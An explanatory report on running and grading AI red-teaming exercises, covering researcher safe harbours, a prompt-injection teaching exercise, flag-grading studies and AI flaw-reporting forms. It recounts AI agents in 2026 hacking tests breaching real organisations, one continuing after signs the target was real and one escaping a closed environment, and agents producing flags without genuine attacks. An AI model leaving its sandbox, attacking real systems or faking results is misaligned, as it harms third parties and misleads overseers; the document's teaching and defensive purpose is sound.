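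The weakness of such a file is that someone has to turn legal prose into "true" or "false". Longpre and colleagues found that developers often claimed in their documentation to support independent research without stating when testing would be acceptable. If a student enters "true" based on a hopeful reading of the terms, the file will permit a test that the provider may not allow.

The condition about self-hosting is also too generous, because a downloaded model still comes with a licence. Llama 2's licence, for example, withdrew permission from anyone who used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Researchers still had a practical reason to prefer self-hosted models, because no company could suspend their accounts in the middle of their work.

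### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. Much published research on jailbreaks breached the terms of the most popular systems. Several companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so the protection was hard to rely on for researchers whose findings might embarrass the company.

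Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how many suspensions there were or how justified each was. They based their description of the wider deterrent effect on informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work. Those discussions left out anyone the terms had frightened off, so the description may understate the problem.

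Under one proposal, companies would make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to threaten or sue a good-faith researcher who follows the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and would not bring claims under the copyright law on bypassing technical locks. It would also waive any conflicting terms of use for that research only. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

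The technical safe harbour covers researchers' accounts, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can no longer log in. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these accounts and would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. It would also have applications for access reviewed independently, let researchers appeal suspensions through a transparent process, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised.

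In return, researchers would have to test only systems in scope, avoid disrupting them, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy of the data.

Critics may worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer this well for legal protection, which depends on what someone did rather than what they called themselves. A court can check afterwards whether the person reported the flaw or sold it. The answer is weaker for account protection, because the provider has to act while suspicious prompts are still arriving, and a researcher's prompts may look exactly like a criminal's.

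Longpre and colleagues offer two ways around this. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's own account keys, with the institution answerable for misuse. The University of Michigan has already played this role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but run a fair appeals process. Longpre and colleagues concede that vetting could fail if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics. Vetting would also do little for capable amateurs without an institution, who would have to rely on appeals.

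A company offering a safe harbour can waive its own civil claims, but it can't prevent criminal prosecution or waive the claims of other people whose records a test exposed. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but tests for abusive or discriminatory answers may not count as security research.

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the limits of the new protection remained unclear.

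### The request for a US copyright exemption

Researchers also sought protection from the government. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and it has allowed one for good-faith security research since 2015. HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, asked for a broader exemption. Its *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* argues that the existing one may not cover AI red-teaming, which looks for more than security flaws.

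The petition concerned "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024), this included research on whether generative AI produced discriminatory or explicit content. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling such research.

The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reported that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from copyright law. An exemption would therefore not have solved them. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that the decision was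 not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

That reasoning gave the researchers part of what they wanted. If a technique does not bypass a lock in the sense of section 1201, nobody needs an exemption to use it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the ruling for this reason, since an industry group, the Hacking Policy Council, had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that such techniques were lawful under the section. But the ruling did not change the provider's terms or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a provider can close an account without mentioning copyright. Perlmutter identified the same obstacle here as Longpre and colleagues, and the account-access half of their proposal addresses it in a way that a copyright exemption would not have.

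The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) describes a notice of 28 October 2026 about the next round of exemptions. The Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption, including the one for good-faith security research, except one for medical device repair, which it will consider afresh. It has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and is taking comments on them until 22 March 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so until then the position for AI researchers will probably remain as the 2024 decision left it.

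### When the participant is an AI agent

Rules written for people rely on abilities that an AI agent may lack. A student who finds an unfamiliar server can stop and email the lab contact, but an agent can ask only if its developer has given it a way to do so and someone is there to reply. A student also knows without being told that the imaginary company does not exist and that a real firm with the same name is off limits. An agent has to work this out from its instructions and whatever it finds, and if the instructions are wrong, it may reach the wrong conclusion even when it reasons carefully.

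CPTC expels people for unprofessional conduct and bans them for 24 to 48 months. A ban does not deter an AI agent, so responsibility has to rest with whoever runs it. OWASP encourages AI tools but ties every submission to a contestant's own account, so a named person is answerable for what the tools produce.

An organiser therefore needs to build the most important clauses into the test environment. The network should refuse connections to anything outside the scope, however the agent interprets its task. *Lab Specification* has students write a function that the testing software calls before every technique aimed at the provider's part of the system, and that returns "allow" or "block". This check can't stop an agent that acts by a route that doesn't call the function. The organiser also needs to enforce the time window, for example with access keys that expire when the test ends, and to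 monitor what the agent does, which replaces the duty to report.

### Tests that left their bounds in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during CTF tests of the models' hacking ability. Hamit (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic found the intrusions in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed after OpenAI announced a breach of its own. The earliest dated from April.

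The first failure was in the network boundary. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments, which the AI security firm Irregular had built, had a route to the open internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, according to O'Neill and Ghaffary in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The two firms evidently had different ideas of what the environment allowed. A written scope agreed by both, followed by a test of the network itself, should catch this kind of mistake.

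Fictional details in exercises also led models to real systems. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company, and a model reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's production data. In another, the fictional instructions mentioned a software package whose name was unregistered in a real public registry. The model published a package there, and it ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. Organisers can guard against both problems by checking every invented name against the real world and using only names and addresses they control.

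If these boundaries failed, little else was in place to contain a mistake. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the safeguards in its public products to measure what they could do. That is a legitimate aim, but it means containment depends entirely on the environment. The models also didn't reliably stop themselves. One ended its attack after concluding that the target was real, while another continued despite evidence that it was.

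Monitoring failed for months, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could have done more to review network logs and transcripts. It halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, and on 27 July notified the organisations it could reach. Two of them had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

Anthropic's new measures mostly concern supervision. It expanded its monitoring of transcripts, improved its tools for investigating them and promised stricter checks on infrastructure that outside partners run. It also brought in METR to review its processes, according to The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* (2026). Anthropic said the general lesson was to hold test environments to the same security standard as other systems. These measures should help people notice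 breaches sooner, and the checks on partners may prevent another open route.

Anthropic called the episode closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the open network route well, but it is less accurate for the run in which a model continued after signs that the target was real.

Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's mistake with an earlier case in which OpenAI's agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a closed environment and then compromised Hugging Face. Checking the configuration would have caught Anthropic's open route, but it can't reveal a vulnerability that nobody knows about. A tester of capable agents therefore needs a second barrier outside the first, and an alarm that goes off when an agent crosses it.

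Tests that Irregular ran for Meta and Google also reached real organisations in 2026, so the problem extended beyond two developers. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, told Reuters he suspected that incidents at other leading companies had gone undetected or undisclosed. He gave no number, but his suspicion is reasonable because most of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

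Some tests cannot run on a closed network because they need internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported finding 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with internet access. The organiser of such a test has to specify which outside sites the agent may contact and what it may do there, and have someone watching who can cut the connection.

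## How is an exercise written down so that others can run and grade it?

The university's rule sheet covers what students may do to the personnel chatbot. A lecturer elsewhere who wants to run the same exercise also needs instructions for rebuilding the chatbot, putting it into the same state as the original and deciding which results deserve marks. Ideally, she should be able to do all this without contacting the author.

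According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the usual CTF package consists of a problem description, a target such as a file or a running service, and an automatic check of the flag. That is enough for someone to play the task, but the lecturer also needs to know which model the author used, how to set it up, and what to do between one student's attempt and the next. A scenario schema has a field for each of these, so missing information is easy to spot.

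### Ten fields and the errors they prevent

The learning goal is what a student should be able to do after the exercise. If the author leaves it out, the exercise may reward the wrong skill. The chatbot exercise is meant to teach students about instructions hidden in documents. A student who gets the record just by asking for it has found a fault in the exercise and learned little about prompt injection.

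The target field records the exact model and version, its settings, and the designer's instructions to it. A lecturer who substitutes a newer model may make the exercise unsolvable. If she then compares her students' marks with last year's, she will attribute the drop to the students instead of the change of model.

Under "synthetic data", the author lists everything invented and says where the marker is. The list helps keep real people's records out of the exercise and lets someone check the invented names. Such a check might have prevented two of the intrusions by Anthropic's models in 2026. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, rule out testing with personal information and suggest testing whether a model can withhold facts about fictional characters instead.

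Starting conditions cover the student's account, the documents already in the chatbot's store and whether the target is working. If two students begin with different documents, their results aren't comparable. The list of allowed actions repeats the scope from the rules of engagement, so that a grader at another university doesn't give credit for a route the author had forbidden.

The author also has to list the expected controls, meaning the defences that are running and the ordinary requests that must still work. Otherwise students may think they have beaten a filter that was never on, or may defend the chatbot by making it refuse everything. In AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, teams attack one another's chat filters, and the organisers discourage blanket refusal by hiding the attacks among a much larger number of harmless queries. Each defending team receives about 60,000 harmless queries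 in two hours and is penalised for blocking them.

A written test of success keeps graders from marking the same transcript differently. Reset instructions keep one student's work from affecting the next student's. Without them, a hostile document left in the chatbot's store could give the next student credit she did not earn. Schwartz and colleagues allow an application to adapt to a user during a session, but require that it can be reset to the same initial state afterwards.

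Labels from shared catalogues help teachers find exercises on a given risk and notice when a course repeats one risk and omits another. Two common catalogues are OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which lists major risks in systems built on language models, and MITRE ATLAS, which describes the tactics and techniques of attacks on AI. The labels are less precise than they look. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) uses both catalogues to label the 11 tasks of a competition. Its text places all 11 under prompt injection, but its table gives that label to only six. OWASP has also renumbered its list between editions, so an author should write out the name of the risk and the edition.

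The last field gives the author and licence, so the lecturer knows whom to ask when something breaks and whether she may change the exercise. Without a licence, an exercise can go out of date because nobody but the author has permission to repair it.

For the personnel chatbot, the completed schema might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Learning goal | Explain how an instruction hidden in a document can take over a chatbot that reads it, and propose a defence |
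| Target and version | Personnel chatbot 1.2, running an open-weight model on the university's servers; model file, settings and designer's instructions attached |
| Synthetic data | 40 invented employees, one with a marker that the setup script generates afresh for each student |
| Starting conditions | Ordinary staff account, empty chat history, 12 harmless documents in the store; the script confirms that the chatbot answers and can read a new upload |
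| Allowed actions | Upload documents you wrote yourself and ask the chatbot questions |
| Expected controls | The chatbot refuses direct requests for another employee's record but still answers questions about leave and the user's own pay |
| Test of success | The marker appears in an answer after the chatbot reads the student's document, in at least 3 of 10 fresh sessions |
| Reset | The script deletes uploads and chat history, restores the records and plants a new marker |
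| Labels | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure; MITRE ATLAS: indirect prompt injection |
| Author and licence | Course team, with a contact address; free to copy and adapt for teaching; the model keeps its own licence |

Each student gets a different marker, so nobody can pass by copying a friend's. The threshold of three successes in ten is a judgement, but some threshold is necessary because a model's answers vary from run to run. The university could publish the whole table, since it contains no working document.

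### Three published formats

AI red-teaming exercises have no common schema, so publishers devise their own formats. Bozdemir and Bertollo wrote in *LLMs adversarial testing with HackerOne*, their 2025 competition announcement, that the field also had no universally accepted best practices. OWASP has since published a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with an eight-phase method for evaluating systems, but it doesn't define a file format for exercises.

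Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* contains 12 challenges from a course that Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez first taught at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. A single file holds the descriptions and objectives, and a script turns it into a working set of labs, so a teacher can change the tasks without rebuilding the rest. The format's weakness is that users choose the target model, so a lab that Microsoft rated easy may be hard with a different model.

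Microsoft withholds very little. It publishes worked solutions to two labs and notes that they also apply to five others. In the original course, reviewers scored students' conversations and gave feedback. The public version includes the code for the reviewers' scoring tool but doesn't use it, so people who practise alone must judge their own success. Self-grading works when a lab hides a password, but some labs ask for instructions for making a weapon, and a beginner can't and shouldn't test whether the model's answer would work. One lab instead asks for profanity about inflation, which practises the same technique and produces a result anyone can recognise.

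NIST's ARIA pilot tested seven AI applications from five organisations, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Its scenarios also used harmless stand-ins. In one, the application had to discuss a television series without revealing anything that happens after a given episode, as a proxy for withholding dangerous biological information. One "test packet" described the permitted information, which the application had to supply on request, and a second described the shielded information, which it had to withhold however the user asked. NIST (2025) counts failing at either task as a guardrail violation, so an application can't pass by refusing to discuss the series.

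Test packets cover expected controls much better than a one-line objective does, but they can't cover everything. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* encouraged testers to try requests that the packets did not explicitly cover, even though assessors would judge the results against the packets. Testers could at least record harmful results outside the scenario in a questionnaire afterwards. NIST has published the scenarios, the testers' instructions and the questionnaires, so another laboratory can reuse the television scenario. But it can't check NIST's scores on the same targets, because NIST identifies the applications in its example results only by letter.

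The third format comes from CSAW, a student-run security event with an annual contest in solving CTF tasks with language models. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, explain that the organisers distribute the tasks in a standard format and include the correct flags. This makes it easy for a teacher to check answers but also for a contestant to copy them. The organisers therefore give no marks for a flag alone and require teams to submit a record of how they reached it.

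### What a flag proves

Checking a flag means comparing two strings, so any two graders will agree. The check shows that the solver had the string, but not how the solver got it. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured how much this matters when the solver is an AI agent. They ran six models on 240 tasks from four widely used collections, covering ordinary CTF subjects such as cryptography and web security. They reconstructed each run from its trace, the record of every command and reply.

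The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the trace contained an attack that led to the flag. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

In 151 cases the task itself exposed the flag, and the agent could read it without attacking anything. In only 17 cases did the agent recall a published solution or look up the answer. Authors can't control what a model has memorised, but they can check whether their task exposes the flag.

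Two of the unsupported runs began with a broken target. In one, the agent couldn't download the file it needed, remarked that the task was "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In the other, the agent couldn't reach the target, so it took the flag from the organisers' write-up online. Both runs counted as solved. A check of the starting conditions before each run should have caught the broken targets.

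An author can't check a task once and know whether every solution to it will be supported, because different models take different routes. Of the 196 tasks that at least one model solved, 40.3% had both supported and unsupported solutions under the strict test, which requires a visible attack. That test also lowered every model's score by between 17.4% and 22.6% and changed the models' ranking. Milner and colleagues didn't find a simple substitute for reading the trace. A keyword check on the command that first revealed the flag marked 28.2% of the supported solutions and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it is useless for telling them apart.

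Two AI models did most of the labelling. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine, but with only 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had shown no attack. A more important limit is that Milner and colleagues had no reference solutions, so "genuine" means that some real attack came before the flag, whether or not it was the one the exercise's author intended. The share of flags that agents won by the intended route could therefore be well below 72.9%. The study also doesn't show how often human students take shortcuts.

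Whether the route to a solution matters depends on the learning goal. The owner of a leaking chatbot wants to know that it leaks, however it happens. The organisers of the competition that Bozdemir and colleagues studied took a similar view and accepted some solutions to the last task that did not use its central feature. A teacher whose lesson is about that feature would have to object to those solutions. In the personnel chatbot exercise, graders need the transcript as well as the marker to see whether the student's document caused the leak.

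### When somebody has to judge

Many failures of AI systems don't produce a string that a flag check can find. For example, a flag can't show that a chatbot gave worse advice to one group of people than to another, so a person or a model has to judge the conversation against a written standard. A judge can also recognise partial results. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* counts a prompt injection as successful when the model acts on the injected instructions, but after a failure the tester still asks how far the injection got and what it enabled. If a hidden instruction changed the personnel chatbot's greeting but released no record, a flag check would give the student no credit, while a judge could see that she had partly succeeded.

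Grading by judgement leaves room for disagreement and doubt, even with careful definitions and harmless subjects. In the ARIA pilot, four trained annotators made 964 risk assessments of conversations about television, meals and travel. In 741 of these, the annotator reached the question of whether the application had violated its guardrail. Annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (about 15%). An author who relies on judgement should therefore decide in advance how to score the "can't tell" cases, because dropping them will produce a different score from counting them as failures.

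### Reading the results of a competition

Solve rates need as much care as judgements, though they look simpler. In September 2025, HackerOne and Hack The Box, which runs a hacking practice platform, held a ten-day AI red-teaming competition. Contestants worked alone on 11 tasks against chatbots. Nine involved extracting hidden data, and two involved pushing a model into a wrong decision, such as raising the priority of a support ticket.

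Bozdemir and colleagues report that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. They conclude that simple guardrails are trivial to bypass while layered defences still frustrate skilled attackers.

The 98% is nearly circular because the paper defines an active player as someone who solved at least one task, so it means that nearly everyone who solved anything solved the easiest task. Of all registrants, 42% solved it. That figure doesn't measure difficulty either, because the rest include both people who never opened a task and people who tried and failed, and the paper doesn't separate them.

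The success rate for the last task depends on which players are counted. Seventy-four players solved it, which is 15% of those who registered, 34% of those who were active and 44% of the 170 active players who opened it. The 44% comes closest to measuring the task's difficulty, although the players who got that far were probably better than average. Similarly, the median time to a first success was about 19 minutes from when a player first opened a task, but 13.6 hours from the start of the event.

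Bozdemir and colleagues also suggest that manipulating a model's decisions is easier than extracting data from it, since the average success rates were 82.5% for manipulation and 74.6% for extraction. But the manipulation average covers only two tasks, and the extraction average includes a deliberately difficult last task. Without that task, the extraction average rises to about 80% and most of the difference disappears. Readers also can't confirm from the published figures that players reliably got past filters by disguising the format of a request, though this may well be true, because each record the paper describes holds a time, a player and a task, not what the player typed.

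The results help order tasks by difficulty. The hardest ordinary task had 133 solvers and the last one had 74, so a teacher who reuses the set might add a task of intermediate difficulty between them. The results don't measure how many real attackers could defeat a commercial product, and nobody tested whether the players had learned anything.

### When students bring AI to the exercise

Xi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study of agents' flags, describe how the CSAW organisers adapted their contest to students who use AI. One principle was to split the 2025 contest into tracks by experience:

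| Track | Participants | Tasks | Time | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-class | 29 | 5 | Five weeks | Live demonstrations, walkthroughs and videos |
| Standard | 265 | 16 | Ten days | Limited help with technical problems |
| Expert | 5 | 50 | Three months | A basic agent to build on |

They also had teams declare how much of the work the AI did, which determined the evidence each team had to submit. A team that guided a model by hand submitted its complete conversations with it. A team with an autonomous agent submitted the agent's code and an unedited record of its actions. Hybrid teams submitted both and had to make clear where control passed between person and machine.

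Judges read these records to check whether the flag followed from the steps before it. They rejected eight submissions in 2024 and 2025. In one, a script carried out several correct steps of a code-breaking attack and then printed a flag that someone had written into its code. In another, a person gave the crucial steps to an agent that was supposed to be working alone. Both submissions had the right flag, so an automatic check would have passed them.

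The organisers revised the scoring every year. Solved tasks made up 50% of the marks in 2024 but 30% in 2025, when creativity rose to 50% and presentation made up the remaining 20%. Autonomous systems with detailed records could also earn a bonus of up to 25%, even if they had solved nothing. This scoring rewards method over luck, but half the score depends on the judges' idea of creativity.

In the standard track, 75 teams enrolled, 38 took part and 22 produced at least one valid solution. The 17 teams that guided a model by hand solved 2.7 tasks on average, compared with 5.5 for the two autonomous teams and 7.7 for the three hybrid teams. Five autonomous and hybrid teams are far too few to show that autonomy helps, and Xi and colleagues acknowledge that the teams that chose it probably had more experience already.

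The conversations are more informative for a teacher. GPT-5.2 sorted 48 of them by how much control the student kept, and two human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked. In 29 conversations, the model led the problem-solving while the student mostly asked for answers, and these averaged fewer than two rounds. The seven conversations in which student and model reasoned together averaged about ten. The study didn't test students' knowledge before and after, so it can't establish who learned more. But a teacher who allowed AI and graded only the flag would have given full marks to students who did little more than ask the model for answers.

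Beginners can also build the rules of evidence into their own tools. Of the 18 in-class teams, 14 added safeguards to their agents, such as blocking them from reading the flag directly or from finishing without evidence of a solution.

### A rubric for learners

For the personnel chatbot, the university could divide 100 points like this:

| Criterion | Points | Full marks | Half marks |
|---|---|---|---|
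| Scope | 20 | The student stayed in scope, or reported a slip the same day | She reported a slip late |
| Success | 25 | The exercise's test of success is met | The chatbot obeyed the hidden instruction but did not release the marker |
| Notes | 30 | Another student can repeat the work on a fresh copy and get similar results | The conversations are complete, but a setting or the number of attempts is missing |
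| Proposed fix | 25 | The student tried the fix, the attack failed more often, and ordinary questions still worked | The fix is plausible but untested |

A student who gets the marker within scope but writes nothing down and proposes no fix earns 45 points, while one who never gets it but documents her attempts and tests a defence can earn 75. This may annoy good attackers, but an employer or vendor would need the notes and the fix from them. If students are allowed to use AI tools, their notes should include those conversations.

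A student who deliberately leaves the scope should lose the whole mark, not just 20 points, because otherwise they could decide that the marker was worth the penalty.

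## What must a report of an AI flaw contain?

A student who writes up the personnel chatbot exercise can leave out many details because the grader already knows the model, the settings and the marker. If she finds the same weakness in a commercial product, the vendor's staff start with only what she tells them. They must identify which of their systems she used, reproduce the failure and decide how soon to fix it.

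### What the recipient needs to know

A product's name rarely identifies the system. When Longpre and colleagues consulted AI developers about FLARE-AI, their common reporting form, the developers pointed out that "Claude" covers several families of models, each with its own versions and modes. People reach those models by different routes, such as Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, and a flaw may exist on only one route. The developers therefore wanted reports to state the model, version and route. They also wanted the reporter's location, because laws differ between countries, and a reliable way to find the conversation in their own logs. Most existing forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

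The report should then give the steps that produced the failure: the starting conditions, every input in order and any settings the finder changed. It should also give the number of attempts and the number of successes, since an attack that works 19 times in 20 calls for a different investigation from one that works once in 20.

Expected behaviour needs its own entry because AI failures, unlike program crashes, are often not obvious. An assistant that reads out a salary may be doing its job if the person asking runs the payroll. The finder has to state what the assistant should have done and the basis for that, such as the vendor's help page.

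The reporter should also say who could be affected. Some harms look minor in a single conversation but serious across millions. The academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. FLARE-AI now has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society.

Finally, the recipient needs to know whether the flaw is already public, or soon will be. If the payload is circulating on social media, the vendor can't wait for the next scheduled update. Recipients called this information critical, yet only two of the forms in the survey included a question about it. They were Google's form and the one from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps vendors deal with flaws that affect several of them.

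OpenAI's *Report content* form warns that the company may be unable to act on a report without enough information. It also asks anyone who reports illegal material to name the law broken where possible, which is a lot to expect from a member of the public.

### Why AI flaws are hard to reproduce

With most software bugs, the same input to the same version causes the same failure. A language model's answers vary because it usually chooses its words partly at random. If an attack works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has about a 34% chance of seeing no failure (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) and may reject a valid report. Ten attempts reduce that chance to about 3%.

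The finder's own figure is uncertain too. If she succeeds six times in 20, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 52%. She should report "6 of 20" so the vendor can calculate the rate and its interval.

At a red-teaming event at the DEF CON security conference in 2024, participants received documents describing what the model was meant to do, prepared statistically valid reports, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Few people who find flaws have that much support, but a vendor could easily provide similar documentation by publishing what its product is supposed to refuse.

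The other difficulty is that companies can update their models without telling users. Most people use models that run on a company's servers, and the company can change the model, its instructions or its filters while keeping the same name on the screen. If an attack stops working, the finder can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw or changed something unrelated, or whether her latest attempts failed by chance. With downloaded software, she could reinstall the earlier version and check, but only the company can do that with a hosted model, and only if it has kept the old version. A report therefore needs the date and time of every attempt.

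Public records of flaws can be incomplete. Security teams track ordinary software flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each one an identifier. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes Google research that found cloud providers often fix flaws discovered by AI tools without requesting an identifier. A hosted chatbot's owner can do the same, leaving no public record of the flaw.

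Counts of AI flaws therefore differ widely. Longpre and colleagues mention only two CVE entries related to machine learning, while Google's researchers tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing. Half of the 2026 disclosures in Google's count concerned frameworks for coordinating AI agents, which are ordinary code around a model. Such code fits the existing catalogue much better than a model's behaviour does.

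### Twelve forms that do not fit together

Until recently, people who found AI flaws either emailed the developer privately and heard no more, or shamed the company on social media, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. In March 2025, in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a group that included Longpre proposed a standard flaw report, a checklist for finders and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI turns the standard report into a working form.

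To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Eleven had a submission form, and the twelfth was a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The table shows six of the 12 alongside FLARE-AI. The last column shows how many of about 30 kinds of information each form collects.

| Form | Total fields | Required fields | Kinds of information |
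|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| AIAAIC, a public incident database | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | 13 | 13 |
| CISA | 28–45 | 18–20 | 17 |
| OECD | 29 | 7 | 21 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 53 | 15 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 17–30 | 6 | 22 |

A longer form may collect only slightly more kinds of information. OpenAI's seven fields cover 11 kinds, while CERT/CC's form is more than three times as long and covers 13. These counts don't measure the quality of the answers, and answers in a few broad free-text boxes are harder to sort by machine.

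The most basic of the five problems Longpre and colleagues identified was that people couldn't find the forms for reporting flaws. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Researchers were also unsure what would happen after they submitted a report. Three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations.

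The anonymity count may already be out of date. Anthropic's form was one of the three, and it runs through HackerOne. HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). If the requirement covers Anthropic's form, people who use it can no longer stay anonymous to HackerOne, though Anthropic might still not learn their names.

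The scope of reporting programmes caused further confusion. Google defined four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three under its reward programme, and it sent complaints about content elsewhere. Organisations also categorised harms differently, so a report written for one couldn't easily be reused for another. Someone who found a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice might have to decide whether it was a vulnerability, an incident or a content violation before choosing a form.

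The third problem was that reports lacked details such as the version and route of access. The fourth was a lack of sharing. Attacks on one model often work on others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, so the finder had to notify each company herself. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling. The last problem was the lack of guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess.

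Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, safety groups, security coordinators, bug bounty companies and policy bodies. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a thorough one. The sessions also led to smaller changes, such as renaming the heading "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because some people thought the original sounded like a confession by the reporter. The designers added an "unknown" option because people otherwise had to guess which model they had used. The form is meant for ordinary users as well as experts, but no group in the published list of participants represents ordinary users, so it is unclear how well they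 would cope with it.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The finder doesn't need to know these terms or choose between them. A "yes" to the third question stops the ordinary process.

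The form has six required fields: the reporter's identifier, the system, the flaw's classification, its description, the type of impact and the time. The paper makes contact details optional elsewhere, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name. Other questions appear only when earlier answers make them relevant, such as questions about an attacker's resources when malicious use is plausible. Once the reporter selects a system, the form shows links to the vendor's policies and suggestions for where to send the report.

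Requiring only six fields keeps the form short, but some of the most useful evidence is optional, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it appears, conversation identifiers and whether the flaw is public. A finder could fill in the six required fields and still send a report that nobody could check. Longpre and colleagues accept that recipients may have to ask follow-up questions. A better compromise might be to require the number of attempts and successes for any flaw in a model's behaviour, since that adds only two numbers to the form.

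Completing the form produces a file in JSON, a common text format that gives every value a label software can read. A second version, JSON-LD, links those labels to shared definitions, so programs from different organisations can all treat "author" as the person who wrote the report. FLARE-AI takes general labels from Schema.org, a widely used public vocabulary, and defines its own for AI-specific information such as the harm caused. It can also convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC and other recipients use.

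A structured report can still contain errors. The paper's sample report describes an attack that extracted part of a model's internal numbers. Its description names two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the field for the affected system names a third, GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenAI would still receive the report because all three models belong to it, but software that sorted reports by model would misfile it. If the models had belonged to different companies, the automatic suggestions could have sent the report to the wrong one.

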